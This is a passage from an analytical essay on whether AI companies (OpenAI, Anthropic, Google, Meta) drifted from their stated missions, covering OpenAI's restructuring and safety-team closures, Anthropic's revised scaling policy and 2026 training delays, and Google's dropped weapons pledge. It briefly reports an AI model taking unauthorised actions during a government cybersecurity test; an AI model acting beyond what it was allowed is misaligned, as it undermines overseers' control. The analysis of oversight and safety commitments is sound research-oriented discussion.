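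| Plan of December 2024 (withdrawn) | The company's own board | No limit | A shareholding, size undecided |
| Recapitalisation, October 2025 | Directors whom the nonprofit appoints | No limit | 26 per cent of the shares, and rights to more |

Microsoft's terms changed at the same time. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft received its 27 per cent stake, then worth about $135 billion, and kept access to OpenAI's technology, now including AGI, until 2032. An independent panel, rather than the nonprofit's board alone, will verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. In return, according to Sherwood News, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

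On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. It said it was announcing the filing because it expected the news to leak, and that some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company (Fortune, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). The listing was soon delayed. The Decoder reported that advisers wanted to wait because technology shares were volatile and SpaceX had done badly after its own listing, while Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion.

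OpenAI went back to private investors in September, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less interested than it had hoped, and it cut those targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) reports that the first $11 billion arrived on 6 November. At the start of December the round was still open, and OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

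### Safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led the team.

Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the promised share and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests.

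OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023, not a fifth of whatever it might have later, so the promise was smaller than it sounded. If its computing power then grew tenfold, the pledge would have come to 2 per cent of the new total. The failure is harder to excuse because keeping the promise would have taken a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power with each new data centre. OpenAI might reply that it had four years to deliver and that other teams took over the work, but it has not published figures that would let anyone check.

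Leike was well placed to know how much computing his team got. He joined Anthropic within weeks, so he had some reason to criticise a competitor, but the anonymous accounts in Fortune agree with his. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and left in April 2024, is harder to suspect of self-interest. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He also refused to sign an exit agreement that barred criticism of the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped such terms after journalists revealed them, and he kept the shares. Other people had signed, so the silence of staff who left before the terms were dropped is not evidence that they were content.

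In October 2024 OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness group, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. The group's head, Miles Brundage, said on leaving that neither was ready. In February 2026 OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team, moved its handful of members to other jobs and made its leader, Josh Achiam, "chief futurist".

The three closures are not equally strong evidence of mission drift. Mission Alignment mainly explained the company's purpose to employees and the public, so closing it probably did little to make any product more dangerous. OpenAI called the move a routine reorganisation, which it may well have been. Superalignment, by contrast, did technical research that OpenAI had described as necessary and had promised resources for.

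### Military work and openness

In January 2024 OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" applications from its usage rules but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or hurt people. In December 2024 it announced it would work with Anduril, an arms company, on defending against drones. In June 2025 the US Defense Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million. Since the recapitalisation, OpenAI has been free to serve national security customers through any cloud provider.

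No founding document rules out military work, so the ban was a policy that OpenAI could change without abandoning its purpose. The phrase "all of humanity" is harder to reconcile with military work. An organisation can argue that everyone is safer if democracies have the best defences, but people on the other side of a war will not feel that they benefit. Whether this is drift depends on what OpenAI's systems end up doing for the armed forces, which we can't know from the rule change.

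OpenAI's retreat from openness dates back to at least 2019, when it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld nearly all the technical details, citing competition as well as safety. It became somewhat more open again in August 2025, when it released two models that anyone could download.

The founders seem to have regarded openness as a means to an end almost from the start. In January 2016, a few weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it would be fine not to share the science as AGI came closer, though sharing would help with recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 to defend itself, and it does answer the charge, at least from Musk, that closing up was a change of purpose.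 But it also shows that the founders privately expected to stop sharing at a time when openness was helping them attract staff. People who joined or gave money because of the public promise can fairly complain that the founders were not candid with them.

### The case against OpenAI

The critics' best argument is that OpenAI's changes mostly loosened its restraints, even if each change had a plausible reason. OpenAI removed its limits on investors' returns, extended Microsoft's licence to cover AGI, which it had originally excluded, and did not deliver the computing power it had promised for safety. If OpenAI were simply learning as it went, one would expect it to tighten its restraints about as often as it loosened them. Its main move in the other direction, the decision to keep the nonprofit in control, came after two attorneys general got involved.

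People who made these decisions also gained from them. Brockman agreed in court that he had paid nothing for his stake, worth almost $30 billion, and that he owed duties to the nonprofit. Molo asked whether he had given back the $29 billion beyond what he had once thought would be enough, and Brockman conceded that he had not.

The nonprofit's finances have also become a problem. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI shares, so delaying a profitable product for safety's sake could cost the Foundation billions. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify, mainly in case AI valuations collapse. Diversifying would also make its oversight of the company more independent. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, presents the Foundation's stake as an advantage because the charity grows richer as the company succeeds. It does, and this gives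 it much the same financial incentive as any other large shareholder.

Other critics think OpenAI was never very committed to its stated purpose, so it had little to drift from. Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, argues that OpenAI's lack of a business model at the start doesn't mean nobody was thinking about profit. Brockman's question about $1 billion fits that reading, though he wrote it nearly two years after the launch. If Merchant is right, OpenAI was never what it said it was, which would be hypocrisy rather than drift.

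### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's best argument is that a laboratory funded by donations could not have done the work. It says it received about $130 million in donations in total. OpenAI says the founders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than any of them thought a nonprofit could raise, and Sutskever's email from that July supports this. His estimate also turned out to be much too low. Deutscher cites a report that OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, over 66 times the most that Sutskever expected the hardware for AGI to cost.

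The evidence that OpenAI needed the money is strong, provided that it had to build AGI itself. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, told the court that each company feels it must be in the race, and that the stakes may make safety secondary. On that view, the money that keeps OpenAI at the frontier also makes the race more dangerous. Russell agreed under cross-examination that the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla was trying to build AGI.

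OpenAI also points out that Musk backed a for-profit arm in 2017, wanted to run it and later started a for-profit competitor, xAI. This seriously damages Musk's credibility as a witness but does much less to answer the wider complaint, because a charity's duties are to the public and don't depend on whether one donor has been consistent.

Altman told the jury it was "wonderful" that the staff's work had created one of the largest nonprofits in the world (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Brockman valued the nonprofit's stake at up to $200 billion, which is plausible. A 26 per cent stake would be worth about $222 billion at the $852 billion valuation OpenAI reached in March 2026. If that valuation includes the $122 billion of new money, and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake would be worth about $190 billion.

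So far the public has received very little of this. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, as Slashdot notes, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end stake. Judging it on that figure would be unfair, because it received the shares only in the last ten weeks of the year. At the time, it also committed an initial $25 billion to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI. Its spending in 2026 and 2027 will be a much better test of whether the stake serves the mission.

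### The change that is hardest to explain

Musk and OpenAI agree on much of the history. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and took $38 million from Musk. All the main founders considered a for-profit company in 2017, and Musk left after they could not agree on its terms. OpenAI created one in 2019, Microsoft invested $13 billion, and some insiders became extremely rich. The nonprofit still exists and holds about a quarter of the business. The two sides disagree about whether anyone promised that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and whether the nonprofit is still meaningfully in charge. The jury answered neither question, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

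OpenAI's clearest broken promise in this history is its failure to give the Superalignment team the computing power it had pledged. But OpenAI could have broken that promise and still served its purpose by doing the same research elsewhere. Removing the limits on profit is harder to explain as a new way of pursuing the same mission, because the mission is about who benefits if OpenAI succeeds, and those limits determined who would.

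Suppose the old limits had allowed investors and staff to take $1 trillion between them, with everything above that going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received little or nothing under the old rules, but would receive $130 billion with 26 per cent of the shares. If OpenAI built AGI and paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $1.3 trillion instead of the $4 trillion due under the old rules. On these invented figures, the nonprofit is better off with shares only if the total payout stays below about $1.35 trillion. Its rights to extra shares would make up some of the shortfall above that level, but later funding rounds will dilute its holding.

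In a May 2025 letter to staff, Altman defended the exchange by arguing that the limits made sense when it looked as though one project might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. He may be right that no company will now earn enough to exceed the limits, but then investors would have given up little by leaving them in place. Removing them is worth a lot to investors only if OpenAI has a real chance of earning the profits that the limits were meant to reserve for everyone else.

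OpenAI can still argue that investors dislike complicated terms and would have charged heavily for accepting a limit that might never matter. That would make the exchange a reasonable price for capital. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair without knowing the total of the old limits across all the funding rounds, which OpenAI has not published.

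## Anthropic: safety commitments revised under competition

Anthropic's best-known restraint was a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and gave competition as a main reason. The case does not involve removing a profit limit, because Anthropic never capped its investors' returns.

### The founding argument

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, left OpenAI with a group of colleagues to start the company. They believed that the most serious dangers might appear only in very capable models, and that some safety methods work only on large ones. Studying either required such models, which hardly anyone outside the leading companies could afford to train. The founders concluded that people who put safety first should run a leading company. They also hoped to influence the industry, since competitors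 and governments pay more attention to a company whose models are among the best.

In a March 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic acknowledged that this plan could backfire. Safety research on large models might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems. Anthropic offered its first model, Claude, as an example of balancing the two risks. It trained Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it only after other companies' public models had come closer to it in capability.

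Anthropic's founding argument makes drift very hard to detect, because it treats commercial growth as a means to safety. An AI company whose leaders care about safety above all and one whose leaders use it as advertising would both train the largest model they could afford, sell access to it and raise money for the next one. An observer could tell them apart only when safety and growth came into conflict, by looking at what each company gave up.

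A company needs models close to the best to study their dangers, but it doesn't need to release the best model. The case for being in front depends on influence, which is much harder to measure than access to such models.

Some critics in the AI safety community think the plan was wrong from the start. Several founders, including Amodei, had led OpenAI's work scaling up the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in January 2020 they published research on how models improve with size. The critics say this helped start the race that Anthropic later gave as a reason to compete. People in the founders' circle had argued that someone else would soon have done the same work. The critics doubt this, because Google did not fully commit to such models until ChatGPT alarmed it. If the critics are right, Anthropic's founding plan was bad, which is a different problem from mission drift.

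### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2023). The policy defined these as disasters directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the American standards for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Higher levels required stricter protection against theft and stricter controls on use. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them faster than it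 could meet the requirements for their level.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure of training compute that also accounts for better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the warnings would begin at 10. A test at 9 units would find nothing, but the next test, at 36, would give the warning while Anthropic still had time to stop.

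Anthropic promised to pause training if a test triggered a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready. It would resume only after putting the required security in place or establishing that the test was too cautious. It also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic considered competition when it wrote these rules. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable, because that reasoning leads to a race to the bottom. It could imagine "a substantial loosening" of the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it said it would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

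The promise to pause was central to how Anthropic presented itself. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called the promise perhaps the most notable part of its policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, understood the promise to mean that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

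### How the promise changed

The table compares the main clauses of the three major versions.

| Clause | September 2023 | October 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training | Pause training | Delay only in two defined situations |
| A careless rival | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | Anthropic will not commit alone to what it recommends for the industry |
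| Preparing for a pause | Manage finances to allow one | Tell people inside the company to expect one | No promise |
| Future safety levels | Define each level before training models at the one below | Define level 4 before releasing a level 3 model | Ask for a strong argument that the model is safe, with no fixed list of controls |
| Public reporting | Test results, where possible | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

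Anthropic began preparing in October 2024 for the concession to competition that news coverage dated to February 2026. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company said that if another developer passed a danger threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, because its models would then add little to a risk the world already faced. If it did so, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. This reversed the 2023 footnote, although Anthropic still promised in the main text to pause.

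Two smaller changes followed in 2025. In March, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that attackers were more likely to misuse a model by bypassing its safeguards than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal one. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed part of the standard in the same month it first had to meet it, when it put the level 3 safeguards into effect.

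Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) completely rewrites the earlier policy. The company now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grades its own progress, but describes the goals as "not hard commitments". In its Risk Reports, it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers.

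Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research in fields such as AI. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic would then delay until it could do the same.

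Neither situation is likely to arise often. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead. The other condition fails if a single competitor is careless. If each of five rivals independently had an 80 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five met it would be only about 33 per cent. The two conditions leave out a close race with at least one careless rival, which is where a promise to pause would do Anthropic the most harm.

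The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more changes by July 2026. In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other situations, but it did not commit to doing so. In July, it clarified that a model does not cross the threshold for automated research if AI is greatly speeding up progress but other factors are slowing it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue rather than accelerate. But the two promises to delay depend on this threshold, so narrowing it also means they apply in fewer situations.

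### Why Anthropic says it changed course

Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan explained the change in an interview with TIME magazine, quoted in Futurism. He said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic makes this argument more fully in the policy. The risk to society comes from all AI systems together. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones determine the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. The world might then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

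In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) reviewed what the first policy had achieved. The policy had led the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such documents. The promise to pause may have contributed to these achievements by making the policy worth taking seriously.

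Other parts had worked less well. Anthropic had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in by the time the hardest safeguards became necessary, but they had moved slowly. Anthropic cited a RAND report's judgment that meeting one level of security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

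Anthropic could have kept the promise to pause but made it meaningless by defining the higher levels so that it would always pass. It says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, since a company concerned only with its reputation might well have preferred the quieter option. However, impossible security requirements are a reason to revise those requirements, and don't explain why Anthropic had to give up the general promise to stop when it could not make a model safe.

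Anthropic also dropped the promise before competition had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. It says in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful companies go ahead, "has not yet arisen", and it had met the level 3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost. A defender could call this honest, because it is better to admit in advance that you won't keep a promise than to break it in a crisis, but it also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

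### Assurances about the frontier

Critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking an earlier, less formal promise. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talking with Amodei that Anthropic had a policy against advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account was ahead of its rivals' models, and it has repeatedly led since.

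Anthropic employees have replied that this was never an explicit commitment, only a description of the company's priorities at the time. The written record partly supports them, since in its 2023 statement Anthropic promised only to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. But two people separately formed much the same impression, which is fairly good evidence that Amodei conveyed it, whether or not he meant it as a promise.

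This matters more than an ordinary misunderstanding between a founder and an investor, because holding back the best models was a way to get the research benefits of the founding plan without speeding up the race. If Anthropic later decided it needed to lead to have influence, that could be a legitimate strategic change, but it should have announced the change and explained it to the people who had relied on the earlier plan.

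### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's purpose when commercial pressure grows, and it can generally elect and remove most of the directors. The board must consult the Trust before changing the scaling policy but does not need its consent. The trustees' only remedy for a bad revision would be to replace directors afterwards.

The 2026 revisions gave the Trust more say over individual decisions. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model mainly because rivals' models are just as dangerous, the Trust and the board must both approve the Risk Report behind that decision. This power could be important because it applies when competition is the company's main justification. Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

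Critics doubt that the trustees would use such powers against management. Anthropic had not published its agreement with investors when the critics examined the Trust, and they suspected that the agreement might prevent directors chosen by the Trust from dismissing the chief executive. They also note that one of those directors, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, had no obvious record of concern about catastrophic risks from AI. A defender could reply that a large company needs directors with business experience. A case in which the Trust had overruled management would be much better evidence of its willingness to act than any director's background, but no such case is publicly known. Even if the trustees were willing to act, superstakeholders could threaten to leave, as happened to OpenAI's board in 2023.

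### Laws, investors and the military

Kaplan's argument gives Anthropic a strong reason to support laws that would slow every company at once. Critics say the company has often worked against such laws. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, would have let the state act against a careless developer before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked legislators to remove that power and to drop a proposed new agency. Critics make similar complaints about its lobbying in Europe and on New York's RAISE Act. Jack Clark, another co-founder, warned that the New York bill could hurt smaller companies, a claim critics dispute.

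Anthropic's defenders reply that opposing parts of a bill is different from opposing regulation. After legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. The company also supported a later California law, SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks.

Amodei has since asked for much stronger rules. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. He also wants the authorities to block the training or release of models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. In 2024, Anthropic had resisted letting authorities act before harm occurs. The critics' complaint will be much weaker if Anthropic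 lobbies for a bill with those powers. But if it supports the idea in essays and weakens each bill that contains it, it will have helped to preserve the competition it gives as its reason for not pausing.

In 2025 Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although he had written that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and acknowledged that the hope of further investment could give such investors "soft power". He proposed to take what money Anthropic could get without conditions and "hold firm if they ask". Selling a small, passive stake does not give investors control, but a company that expects to need ever more capital will find it hard to refuse investors it hopes will invest again.

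Anthropic's record on military work is more favourable to the company. Some early supporters regard its sale of Claude to the US Defense Department as a departure in itself, although nothing in its stated purpose forbids the work. It kept limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which the department demanded that it drop in February 2026. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* connects the new scaling policy with the department's threats, and the events did happen in the same week. But Anthropic refused the demand and lost government business as a result. Commercial pressure alone doesn't explain very well why the company gave up a promise about training that had not yet cost it much but kept limits on use that cost it a great deal, though the refusal also won it admirers among customers and recruits.

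Anthropic filed for its share sale in June 2026 and completed it on 19 November. The sale was compatible with the founding plan, which depends on capital, and the money would make it easier to survive a pause. But Anthropic now has public shareholders who bought shares expecting growth, and it no longer promises to manage its finances so that it can stop.

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic slowed down twice in 2026. In late July the company reported two safety incidents. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after an incident of its own. Amodei, Kaplan and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI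 companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it then had. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" for such a close race. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*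 (Rojas, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The figure is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

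Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days, so far only as an experiment, before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. The forecasters consider this more important. They estimate that continuing the practice throughout the time when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

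These estimates measure how long the delay puts off danger, but Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training began. If six weeks of work stopped someone from stealing the next model, the delay would be worth far more than three days. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post defended the announcement, arguing that moving researchers to safety work is also a sacrifice. Lifland welcomes the steps but thinks making the risk very small would take years of slower development and an international agreement.

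The delay also complicates Kaplan's explanation. He said in February that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training, yet by the end of the year the company had postponed a major training run without waiting for its competitors to do the same. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because a company may be able to pause for six weeks but not indefinitely. But Anthropic evidently believes that some pauses are worthwhile even when competitors carry on, so it could have kept a binding promise to make short ones.

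Under the 2023 policy, a failed test would have triggered a pause, and outsiders would have known roughly what Anthropic had to do before resuming. In 2026, Amodei decided when to stop, and he will decide when the work is good enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee whom Nolan interviewed, welcomed the summer pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI cannot be built safely. Critics have asked for years what evidence would convince him, but Anthropic has not given a clear test.

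### Whether competition can justify withdrawing the promise

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. The rope would have been useless if the crew had agreed to untie him when the singing started. Similarly, a promise to pause is of little use if a company can drop it under competition, because a company without competitors could pause whenever it liked and would hardly need to promise.

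Anthropic could reply that it has learned that keeping the promise would do harm, and so is not giving in to temptation. Whether that is true depends on how rivals respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if every company races. If Anthropic pauses and the others carry on with less safety research to draw on, the chance might rise to 11 per cent, and Kaplan would be right. If a pause by one of the leaders eased the pressure on the others or persuaded a government to act, the chance might fall to 7 per cent, and Anthropic should keep its promise. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures. Competitors copied Anthropic's original policy within months, which gives some support to the second possibility.

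Anthropic was also entitled to change the policy, since it had said from the beginning that it would revise it, and it published its reasons when it did. But it had named an extreme emergency and consultation with governments as the circumstances that might justify a substantial loosening, and had specifically refused to accept ordinary competition as an excuse. If it had promised in 2023 to pause unless a careless rival was close behind, it could have used that exception in 2026 without breaking its word, though the promise would have impressed fewer people.

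Anthropic can therefore defend the withdrawal as a judgment about how to reduce risk, but the promise can no longer serve as a guarantee against competitive pressure. Although the withdrawal doesn't prove that the company has abandoned its purpose, it makes abandonment harder to detect, because outsiders had known in advance from the promise to pause when the company's growth was supposed to stop.

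## Google, Meta, xAI and MIRI: four other changes of course

Google, like Anthropic, withdrew a public promise about what it would refuse to do. But Google's promise only limited how it would use AI, and was never part of the stated purpose of Google or its laboratory DeepMind.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 on the understanding that nobody would use its technology for military purposes and that Google would set up an ethics board to oversee it. The terms were private, and Google never said who sat on the board. DeepMind's leaders later asked for more legal independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021.

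Google made a public pledge only after a revolt by its staff. In 2018 it was developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, under a programme called Project Maven. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking the chief executive to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned the following month. In June Google published a set of AI principles, which it called "concrete standards". It promised not to design or deploy four kinds of AI:

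- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies mainly meant to injure people
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

The pledge left plenty of room for military work. Google said in the same document that it would keep helping armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue. It let its Project Maven contract lapse, although it isn't clear that the pledge ruled out the project. Software that picks out people in drone footage doesn't injure anyone, but an officer may use the results to choose a target.

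In February 2025 Google replaced these principles with new ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google had dropped the section on weapons and surveillance and now promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, announced the change.

Two of the four promises partly survived. Google's *Responsible AI* says the company will stay consistent with international law and human rights, and will assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". Google used almost the same test in 2018 for technologies that might cause overall harm. But it dropped its flat refusal to work on weapons and on surveillance that breaks international norms. Under the 2018 rules, if an army had asked for software to aim a gun, Google would have had to refuse, even if it believed the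 gun would save lives. Under the 2025 rules, it can accept if it judges the benefits to be large enough.

Google gave several reasons for the new principles. AI had become a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published common frameworks for it, and countries were competing to lead in it. Google thinks democracies should win that competition, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together to support national security.

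This is a serious argument for helping democratic countries defend themselves. But Google didn't apply it to the bans it had dropped, or mention in the announcement that it had dropped them. The argument is also a weak reason to drop the surveillance ban, because democracies can lead in AI without breaking international norms on surveillance. In 2018 Google said it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned more, so it was entitled to revise the principles, but it has not explained what it learned about weapons.

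Human Rights Watch responded that the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. Some employees had objected to Google's military and government work well before it dropped the bans. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter that year asking the company to end its military contracts. Google said Nimbus was not for weapons or intelligence work. If the protesters were right about how Google's customers used the technology, the company had departed from its pledge before it changed the text.

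Since then Google has done more defence business. The US Defense Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and in December chose its Gemini model for the launch of an AI service for military and civilian staff. The 2018 pledge would probably have allowed a general-purpose assistant like this, so the service doesn't show that removing the bans made a difference. In a February report, Google (2026) said the revised principles still guided its work.

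Google dropped a constraint, a limit on how an organisation may pursue its purpose. DeepMind's aim of benefiting humanity doesn't settle whether it should help a democratic army, and people who share that aim disagree. Employees who joined or stayed because of the pledge have a stronger case that Google broke a promise than that it drifted from its mission.

The constraint may have mattered more at DeepMind, whose founders made it a condition of selling the company. Hassabis later signed the revised principles, which no longer contained it. He might have changed his mind because the world became more dangerous, or because he had spent eleven years inside a company that wanted government customers, and his signature is consistent with either explanation.

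### Meta's open models

Meta's promise was about access to its technology. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, defending the release of the weights of Meta's Llama models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without going through its maker. Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer and would stop a few companies from controlling the technology.

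Zuckerberg was just as frank in the letter about Meta's own interests. He didn't want Meta to depend on a rival's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones, and he expected outside developers to improve Llama. Giving the models away would cost Meta little, he wrote, because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". In an interview that spring, he had said that Meta would stop releasing models if their abilities changed so much that releasing them became irresponsible.

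A year later he sounded more cautious. He wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the benefits of superintelligence should be shared as broadly as possible, but that new safety concerns meant Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to release less.

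In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept it closed. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy and reported that Meta's shares rose 6 per cent. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include new open models.

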